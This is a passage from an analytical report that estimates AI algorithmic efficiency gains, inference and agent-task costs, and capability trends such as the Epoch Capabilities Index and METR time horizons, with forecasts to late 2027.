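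Speedrun participants have reduced the computation about 30-fold. Gundlach treats this as progress since GPT-2 in 2019, which gives 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.58-fold his earlier paper implies for models of about 10¹⁸ operations. The agreement is weaker than it looks. Measured from the start of the speedrun, the rate would be more than fivefold a year, because participants made all these improvements in about two years of concentrated effort. For 2019 to 2023, which both approaches cover, the speedrun suggests a total gain of 6.8-fold and the earlier experiments only 2.9-fold.

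Gundlach thinks that the earlier paper probably missed some innovations and that some speedrun tricks work only at one model size or only in this contest. The gains were slightly larger for smaller models, so there is little evidence that these methods become more valuable as models grow.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He counts better data, longer context and faster software separately, and argues that faster software cannot produce endless exponential growth because processor utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent.

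Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, a 600-fold difference over seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, faster software for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to show that his account was plausible and did not measure them separately.

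One reader of Byrnes's first version objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, and listed about 15 others that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used, including an optimiser called Muon that may be worth a factor of two by itself. Byrnes incorporated some of this criticism in his second version, which raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study covered only innovations up to early 2023 because it was meant to explain Epoch AI's figure for that period.

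Byrnes also disputes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible without counting some hardware progress twice. But another reader pointed out that Amodei was estimating the current rate. Progress may have been slower before.

### Better data and stronger teachers

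Better data may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that it is misleading to use the term for all improvement that added computation doesn't explain. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, pay experts to write examples and use models to generate training text for specific skills.

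In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested combinations of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to the carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

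Replacing both together produced a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the two gains overlap considerably when measured in computation.

The balance may differ for frontier models. A small model can learn only a little and benefits greatly from careful data selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many recipe changes are also meant to keep large training runs stable, and small runs do not show this benefit. The results also depend on the test. Models trained on a dataset containing code, patents and scientific papers scored lower than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because Patel and Han used fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice English questions.

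Better data is a less convincing explanation for Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which was based on how well models predict text. Byrnes points out that better training data helps only slightly with predicting a fixed test text. It helps much more with answering benchmark questions, which Epoch AI's later study and MIRI used. Scale dependence therefore explains more of the 2024 estimate, and data probably explains more of the higher ones.

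Distillation affects the catch-up figures most. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance and took only 3 per cent as much computation to train, not counting BERT's own training. One of Byrnes's readers argued that developers get this kind of gain only once, when they first adopt distillation, and that small models afterwards improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that a stronger teacher lets a smaller student reach the same score. If he is right, distillation can keep reducing the computation needed to match old results as long as the best models improve, even if training methods at the frontier stop improving.

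Known distilled models do not appear to drive Epoch AI's main 2025 estimate, which was 6-fold without them and about 5-fold with them. But removing every distilled model from the data is hard because developers often don't say whether they used distillation. Epoch AI thinks even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

### A dependable direction without a dependable rate

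The claim that this feature persists is well supported, since developers have kept finding ways to train models with less computation. It is also fairly safe to say that the computation needed for the same performance will keep falling for the next generation or two. Nearly every method of measuring efficiency shows a gain, including experiments that hold data, size or computation fixed. The greatest risk to this prediction is a limit on data, because most of the public datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Synthetic data could extend that stock, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

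No single annual rate of improvement is well supported. Small-scale experiments give about 1.6-fold a year, equations fitted to released models usually give 3-fold to 6-fold, and catch-up estimates start at around 16-fold. Over two years, these rates compound to 2.6-fold, 9-fold to 36-fold, and more than 250-fold. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from what the researchers counted and what they held fixed, so averaging them would not produce a better forecast.

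Post-training makes the rate even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved performance on some benchmarks by about as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining computation would have, but they also cost more to run. Too little is known about the computation used in post-training to measure a trend. Ho guesses that the rate for all of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and he warns that this guess might change from one day to the next.

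A government that wants to know when smaller developers could reproduce a dangerous capability should use the catch-up estimates, with a range at least as wide as MIRI's. Those estimates would be far too high for predicting what a leading developer could do if its computing budget stopped growing. The small-scale rate of about 1.6-fold is a better starting point for that prediction, with an allowance for post-training and for methods that help only in large models.

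## The price of a given capability and the cost of a task

Better training methods lower the cost of building a model, but customers pay to use it. Four figures describe what they pay, and people often confuse them. The list price is what the developer charges per million tokens. The price of a fixed score is the least a customer can pay for a given benchmark result on a given date. The cost of a completed task also depends on how many tokens an agent uses and how often it fails. The cost of running the newest model at full effort is the price of the best performance available, which keeps improving.

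The price per token and the cost of a task can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI gives an example in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only threefold because each token had become almost three times as expensive.

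### Cuts and rises in list prices

In November 2025, Anthropic cut the prices of its Opus models to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. The next four Opus models had the same prices. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, reports that the next cut came on 22 September 2026, when Opus 5.5 launched at $4 and $20.

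OpenAI's prices rose over part of the same period. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), a paper on agent software, lists GPT-5.4 at half the price that Finout (2026), another cost-tracking company, gives for that model's successor. The figures for GPT-6 Sol come from *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that itemises its AI costs.

| Model | On sale by | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
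|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |

OpenAI charges $10 for input to GPT-6 Astra, twice as much as for GPT-5.5 and four times as much as for GPT-5.4, but it also sells GPT-6 Sol for less than GPT-5.4. Anthropic also added a more expensive line, Fable, above Opus. The gap between a developer's expensive and cheap models has therefore widened, so a forecast of the next model's price has to specify which model it means.

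Costs can also rise while list prices stay the same. Finout reports that Opus 4.7's new tokeniser, the component that divides text into tokens, raised effective costs by up to 35 per cent for customers moving from Opus 4.6. If Opus 5.5 uses the same tokeniser, the same text could still cost up to 8 per cent more than it did with Opus 4.6, despite a 20 per cent price cut (0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08).

Developers rarely lower the price of a model already on sale, so customers save mainly by switching to a newer one. Opus 5 still costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) assembled 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that existing models became only about 7 per cent cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

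### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI measured that saving by picking scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks and tracking the cheapest model that could match each one. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) reports that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The median, based on the fitted prices in Epoch AI's data, was just under 50-fold a year.

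GPT-4, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model exceeded that score at $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI's fitted price line falls 40-fold a year, but these two prices imply a fall of only about 27-fold a year, because the line starts above the first price and ends below the last.

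The steepest price trends are based on very little data. The trend for matching GPT-4o's GPQA score covers only four models over seven months, yet it implies a decline of about 860-fold a year. Epoch AI itself doubts that the fastest declines will persist. Price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, so a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use.

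Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the second problem by calculating the cost of a whole benchmark run. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used by the lowest price on offer at the time. They then fitted an equation to runs priced between April 2024 and November 2025:

log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is the date, and the logit function stretches differences between scores near 0 and 100 per cent. β₂ measures how cost changes over time at a constant score. The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. The table gives the factor by which cost fell each year, with 90 per cent intervals. A factor below 1 means that cost rose.

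| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8-fold (2.1 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME, mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0-fold (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | 1.6-fold (0.4 to 6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The result for software rests on 13 prices and is compatible with no fall at all. Two choices probably push the other estimates up. The researchers kept only models that improved on score or cost, which favours finding a decline, although a customer looking for the best deal would select the same way. They also left out price increases caused by cheap hosts dropping an old model, even though customers who still need that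 model face those increases.

How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. The price fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest GPQA range and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A simple classification task may therefore get cheaper far more slowly than a difficult one.

Zhu asked how fast the price of capability fell across the whole market, instead of only among the cheapest models. His method, known as a hedonic index, combines many benchmarks into one capability score θ and fits

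log p = α + βθ + δₜ

where p is the price per token and δₜ is the effect of month t. If δₜ falls, a given capability has become cheaper. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, equivalent to a 40 per cent fall in price, or 1.7-fold. The 95 per cent interval runs from 10 to 59 per cent. The average posted price actually rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models at similar prices.

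Half of the index's decline came in February and September 2025, mostly because of new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The size of the decline also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Zhu found signs that six of the ten tests linking older and newer models may have leaked into training data. Removing those tests hardly changed the ranking of models but reduced the value the index put on each step in capability. Across these choices, the fall ranges from 29 to 59 per cent a year. An earlier version of the paper reported a faster decline, which Zhu corrected because the final month's prices came from a different source.

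Zhu's result differs from Epoch AI's partly because he averaged over models that were good and bad value. But he also tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of capability, and those prices fell only 1.6- and 2.3-fold a year. The different periods covered probably matter more. Epoch AI's data end in early 2025 and include the first price collapse after GPT-4, while Zhu's include the months of 2026 when prices were flat. Some of the newer evidence still shows a fast decline. Among 56 models with usage data for 2025, Zhu's index fell about 7-fold a year, or about 22-fold when models were weighted by usage.

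Evidence on the cost of completed tasks is thinner. Zhu reports that Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, in *The plunging price of thought*, estimate that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Their estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models and reasoning settings. Zhu can't test it with his own data, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on that cost frontier and the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026. He withdrew the result on task prices he had published in August.

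Epoch AI's estimate of "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year and the FrontierMath example, which works out at about 5-fold a year, both agree with *The Price of Progress*. That range describes 2024 and 2025 reasonably well for a customer willing to switch models, but the first half of 2026 is a reason not to assume it holds every year.

### Chips, algorithms and profit margins

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold yearly fall in price to algorithms, a category in which they include better data and distillation as well as model design. Chips account for another part, through the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar that Epoch AI estimates. Multiplying the two gives

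3 × 1.49 ≈ 4.5-fold a year

which is slightly below the 5- to 10-fold total and almost equal to the figures for open-weight models.

This agreement is weak evidence because Gundlach and colleagues did not measure the contribution of algorithms separately. They divided the price trend for open-weight models by a 1.43-fold hardware gain, so multiplying the result by a similar hardware gain has to return nearly the same trend. The check shows only that the newer chip estimate slightly lowers the contribution of algorithms, from about 3.2-fold to 3.1-fold. That contribution also depends on selecting the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the same calculation gives 1.9-fold for mathematics and no improvement for science.

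The rest of the total could come from falling profit margins. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared the overall price trend with the open-weight one, and the ratio was about 1.2 for science and 2.5 for mathematics. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise. They also found that the price of models scoring between 40 and 60 per cent on GPQA dropped suddenly, with no such drop among open-weight models. They suspect competition caused this.

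Falling margins cannot drive prices down indefinitely. If competition forces a developer that charges three times its costs to charge only its costs, its price falls by two-thirds. After that, the price can keep falling only if costs fall. When customers want more computing power than providers can supply, a developer can also keep the savings from cheaper inference instead of lowering its prices.

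In November 2026, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. Its list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, also reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which limit agents more than arithmetic does. Each unit of computing power could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much agent work. If chip performance per dollar also improved at its average rate of 1.49-fold that year, hardware alone made agent work about 2.6 times cheaper. This estimate combines figures from different periods, but it suggests that 1.49-fold understates the yearly hardware improvement for agents.

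A shortage of memory chips, which hold the parameters and KV caches, works against these gains. For example, if memory made up 30 per cent of a processor's price, doubling memory prices would make the processor cost 30 per cent more and reduce a year's improvement in performance per dollar from 1.49-fold to 1.15-fold.

Much of that increase would reach the cost of inference. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, the construction cost is $7.6 billion a year, or almost 90 per cent of the total annual cost. But providers already own many of their chips, so a shortage would raise their average costs gradually, as they buy new ones. More efficient attention would reduce the effect.

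### The newest model at full effort

Customers who always want the best result have faced rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of a run constant roughly halved the measured rate of improvement, which means that much of the progress came with higher spending. Cost had a much smaller effect on progress in mathematics and software.

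These rates are based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and they cover the period when reasoning models first appeared. The move from short answers to thousands of tokens of reasoning multiplied costs, which are unlikely to rise that fast again. Even so, it is safer to expect the best results to become more expensive than to assume their price will fall the way the price of an old score does.

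A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more to run. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports what Artificial Analysis spent to run its set of tests in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens and cost $1,498, while GPT-5.1 used 81 million and cost $859.

The cost gap between models has since become very large for some kinds of work. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared the cost of agents that answer questions about business data, at list prices from 6 October 2026. One attempt cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model from Z.ai, a 154-fold difference. Using several agents together multiplied costs by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model. These are costs per attempt, so a cheap agent that often fails may be a worse deal than it appears.

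### Calculating the cost of one agent task

An agent's bill has three main parts, because providers charge different rates for new input, input they can read from a stored KV cache, and output. The expected cost of a completed task is

cost = (F · p_F + C · p_C + O · p_O) / s

where F, C and O are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens in an average attempt, each p is the corresponding price, and s is the share of attempts that succeed.

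*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports token use for GPT-5.4 on a set of command-line tasks. The average attempt used about 20,000 uncached input tokens, 49,000 cached input tokens and 17,000 output tokens. At GPT-5.4's respective prices of $2.50, $0.25 and $15 per million tokens, an attempt cost 32 cents, about four-fifths of it for output. The agent solved 36 of 80 tasks, so the cost per solved task, including failed attempts, was 71 cents.

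In longer tasks, most tokens are cached input. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), 90 to 94 per cent of a coding agent's tokens were cached input, and only about 3 per cent were output. At Kimi K3's prices, output still accounted for at least half the cost.

The next example is a task with a similar mix that takes two million tokens, most of them repeated. It uses the prices from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, where cache reads cost $0.20 per million tokens.

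| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 100,000 | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Cached input | 1,850,000 | $0.20 | $0.37 |
| Output | 50,000 | $20.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | | $1.77 |

If an attempt costs $1.77 and 60 per cent of attempts succeed, a completed task costs $1.77 / 0.6 = $2.95. Without caching, each attempt would cost $8.80. *WorkFactory* (2026), a study of agents for professional work, assumes that 99.2 per cent of input comes from the cache, which would reduce the cost per attempt to $1.45. A share of 90 per cent would raise it to $2.13. Some providers also charge extra for storing tokens in the cache. At the 25 per cent surcharge that Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6, storing all the fresh input would add 10 cents.

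The token counts should come from a sample that includes failed attempts. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive attempt at a coding problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Agents also did worse on problems where they used more input, so averaging only the successful attempts would probably underestimate the cost.

Dividing by the success rate assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. That is wrong if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, because retrying a task it can't solve only adds cost. The formula also assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing. If a person paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, that adds $5 to the $1.77 spent on the model, and the cost per completed task rises from $2.95 to (1.77 + 5) / 0.6 = $11.28.

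### How a 20 per cent price cut becomes a 40 per cent saving

Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5 for typical work, although its main token prices are only 20 per cent lower. The obvious explanation is lower token use:

0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

By this calculation, the new model uses 25 per cent fewer tokens. Anthropic does say that it uses fewer, but the calculation leaves out cached input, which became 60 per cent cheaper. If cache reads made up a share c of the old bill, the combined effect of the price changes is

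price ratio = 0.8(1 − c) + 0.4c = 0.8 − 0.4c

If cache reads make up none of the cost, the model has to use 25 per cent fewer tokens to reach the 40 per cent saving. If they make up half, the price cuts account for the whole saving. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that cache reads made up 27 to 38 per cent of the cost, and Kimi K3's three prices are in almost the same proportions as those of Opus 5. For that kind of work, the model has to use only 7 to 13 per cent fewer tokens.

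The result is similar for the two-million-token task, which would cost $2.68 per attempt at Opus 5's prices and $1.77 at Opus 5.5's, a saving of 34 per cent with no change in token use. Using about 9 per cent fewer tokens would raise the saving to 40 per cent. A chatbot that answers short, unrelated questions benefits little from cheaper cache reads, so its bill might fall by only slightly more than 20 per cent.

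### What the same task might cost in late 2027

A company that keeps using Opus 5.5 should expect to pay about the same in a year. At the 7 per cent yearly decline that Zhu found for existing models, the example task would fall from $2.95 to about $2.75. Any larger change in cost would depend on whether the company switches to the cheapest model that can do the job or always buys the newest one.

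A reasonable central forecast is that the cost of the same capability will fall threefold, which is midway on a logarithmic scale between Zhu's 1.7-fold and the 5.3-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for science questions. A reasonable range is 1.5-fold to 10-fold, or $2 to $0.30 per completed task. These limits are a judgement, since the records are too short to estimate an error from past yearly changes. Another flat period like early 2026 could leave the cost close to $3. But Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable 5 cost 2.5 times as much per token in July as Opus 5.5 did in September, so prices at that level of performance have probably started falling again.

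For the newest model at full effort, a sensible central assumption is that the cost per attempt triples. This is at the bottom of the historical range of 3-fold to 18-fold because the arrival of reasoning was a one-time jump. The cost could triple if the price per token were 1.5 times as high and the model used twice as many tokens. The assumed range runs from no change to a tenfold rise, which would occur if the chosen model were priced at $10 and $50 and used four times as many tokens. The table assumes that the newest model succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts.

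| Case | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 today | $1.77 | 60% | $2.95 |
| Same capability in late 2027 | $0.59 ($0.18 to $1.18) | 60% | $1.00 ($0.30 to $2.00) |
| Newest model in late 2027 | $5.31 ($1.77 to $17.70) | 80% | $6.60 ($2.20 to $22) |

In the central forecasts, the newest model costs almost seven times as much per completed task as the cheaper model. The gap narrows if a person has to check each attempt. At $5 per check for either model, a completed task costs about $12.90 with the newest model and $9.30 with the cheaper one, so a modest improvement in reliability or checking time could make the newest model the better choice. The cheaper model has a much larger advantage on work that software can check automatically, such as code with good tests.

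## Forecasting capability from durable trends

A forecaster can estimate how capable AI models will be at the end of 2027 either by extending the past growth of a capability measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or by forecasting the inputs, mainly computation and training efficiency, and estimating how much capability they will produce. Extending the measure requires fewer assumptions but gives no warning when the cause of the growth is about to change. Forecasting the inputs can give that warning, but converting them into capability adds error.

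### How Epoch AI turns benchmark results into one score

The ECI's method assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. One extra unit of ability raises this to 73 per cent, and three extra units raise it to 95 per cent. A fourth unit adds only 3 percentage points, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks to tell the best models apart.

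Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a new result can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1 points in the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, and 162 in a comparison it published on 16 September.

Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate has also changed. In December 2025, its *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 13 to 18. The current estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024.

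A single score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Epoch AI puts Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164. In most generations, Claude models have done better at software than their general scores suggest, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The software version of the index is therefore more useful to a company that mainly needs programming.

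### Backtests to September 2026

In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record with 130 points. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so extending their trend to Astra's release on 3 September 2026 gives

130 + 6 × 2.2 ≈ 143

Astra scored 23 points more. Even this backtest uses some hindsight, because Epoch AI estimated the 6 points from models released up to February 2025. The rise from GPT-4's score of 126.2 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 works out to only 3 points a year.

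A forecaster in August 2025 could have done much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.8 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 eleven months later, a gain of 15.8 points a year. The table compares these forecasts with two others.

| Basis of the growth rate | Points a year | Starting score | Forecast for 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 130 (June 2024) | 137 |
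| All record models without reasoning | 6 | 130 (June 2024) | 143 |
| o1-preview to GPT-5 | 15.8 | 150 (August 2025) | 167 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 11.5 | 150 (August 2025) | 162 |
| Epoch AI's published rate, December 2025 | 15.5 | 153 (November 2025) | 165 |
| Astra's actual score | | | 166 |

The forecast of 167 was nearly perfect partly because of its start date. Starting three months later, with the full version of o1, lowers it to 162. All the scores also come from the 2026 edition of the index. The rate published in December 2025 is a fairer test because it predates Astra by nine months, and its forecast was off by only about one point.

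The June 2024 forecast failed because of a new training method. Models without reasoning stayed close to their own trend, and GPT-4.5 was two points above it in February 2025. But the reasoning models started about 5 points higher and then improved more than twice as fast. The initial jump accounts for about 5 points of the 23-point error, and the faster growth accounts for about 15. The trend for reasoning models has held for a year beyond GPT-5, but another change of method could also break this trend.

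Epoch AI also compared eight types of curve by fitting each to early data and measuring its errors on later models. On three of four measures, including the ECI, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning did best overall. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test cannot rule out a gradual speed-up. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI thinks this setup may differ too much from the tasks that recent training has focused on.

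### A forecast for the end of 2027

At 14 points a year, scores would rise from Astra's 166 to about 185 by the end of 2027. That increase would be almost as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for a record model on 1 January 2027 is 166.2 to 176.4. Extending both bounds at their recent pace to 1 January 2028 gives roughly 179 to 193. This range accounts for uncertainty in the scores, the slope and the scatter of models around the trend line, but it assumes that the trend stays linear. The record would be about 174 if growth fell back to 6 points a year, and about 203 if growth doubled to 28 points a year.

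There has been one clear break in the three and a half years since GPT-4. If breaks came at random at that rate, the chance of another by the end of 2027 would be about 30 per cent. A single break is very weak evidence of how often they happen, but it is a reason to plan for the wider range of 174 to 203.

The forecast also depends on developers continuing to release their best models, because the ECI covers models that Epoch AI can test. If a developer kept its strongest model for internal use, publicly measured scores could level off while the company's internal models kept improving.

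### METR's time horizon

The time horizon of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs a model six times on each task. It fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

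where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete half of two-hour tasks and 80 per cent of half-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

The growth rate depends heavily on which models go into the fit. The table extends a 16-hour horizon from May 2026 to the end of 2027, using the doubling times METR (2026) published in January.

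| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | About 130 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | About 390 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | About 1,700 hours |

At 40 hours a week, these horizons are about three weeks, ten weeks and ten months of work. The fastest doubling rate is 2.2 times the slowest, similar to the 2.3-fold gap between the ECI's rates of 6 and 14 points a year. The horizon forecasts spread much further apart than the ECI forecasts because differences in doubling rate compound.

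METR also ran out of sufficiently long tasks. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecast that starts from 16 hours therefore begins at the limit of reliable measurement.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in short time horizons.

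Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, that shift equals about five months of progress.

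METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this progress has also become harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Forecasts from either the ECI or the older horizon series should therefore apply mainly to work that software can check.

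### Whether computation can keep growing fivefold a year

According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year. Both rates can continue for a while, but only if the largest training runs use twice as much of the available capacity each year, either by running on a larger share of the chips or by running for longer. If runs stayed the same length, one that takes 5 per cent of new capacity today would take 80 per cent after four years. If developers increased only the length of their runs, a three-month run would grow to four years over the same period.

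The largest sites may grow more slowly than training computation. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has as much computing power as 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That is a 2.5-fold increase in about 14 months. If training computation grew fivefold a year, it would increase 6.4-fold over the same period, so a run that used all of the largest site would have to last 2.6 times as long. Developers can postpone this by connecting several sites, and they have more room to grow if their current runs use only part of a site.

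Epoch AI estimates that training costs also grow 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with training computation growing fivefold a year while computing power per dollar improves 1.49-fold. With the same improvement, total chip spending would need to grow only about 1.7-fold a year to buy 2.5 times as much computing power. If both trends continue, the largest training runs will take a growing share of AI budgets while serving customers also requires more chips.

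Power is less likely to cause a sudden stop before the end of 2027. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most large sites that will be ready by then should already be under construction. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI power capacity was comparable to New York State's peak demand. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated computation, power and data to 2030 and found that the bottlenecks could probably be overcome.

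A rough conversion shows how much a slowdown in computation would matter. In the equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability rises by k · ln(growth in computation) plus the yearly gain from better methods and data. With the paper's averages, this gives

0.168 × ln 5 + 0.297 = 0.57 units a year

which is close to the 0.55 units by which the best models improved. If computation grew only 2.5-fold, the total would fall to 0.45, or about 80 per cent as much. Applied to the ECI, that would be about 11 points a year instead of 14, and the record at the end of 2027 would be 181 instead of 185.

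If the growth rate of computation halved, the effect would still be hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter at the end of 2027. The real effect could be larger, because some efficiency gains depend on training bigger models. It would also accumulate, so including the slower case matters much more in a forecast for 2030 than in one for 2027.

### Pauses and calls for a slowdown

Developers also paused some training in 2026 over safety concerns. At 14 points a year, a two-week halt to all frontier progress would leave the ECI about half a point below trend, and a six-month halt would leave it 7 points below. Partial pauses should have a smaller effect, since research and other training can continue. The effect of a pause appears in the ECI only when later models come out, so Astra's score is poor evidence of how much the pauses matter.

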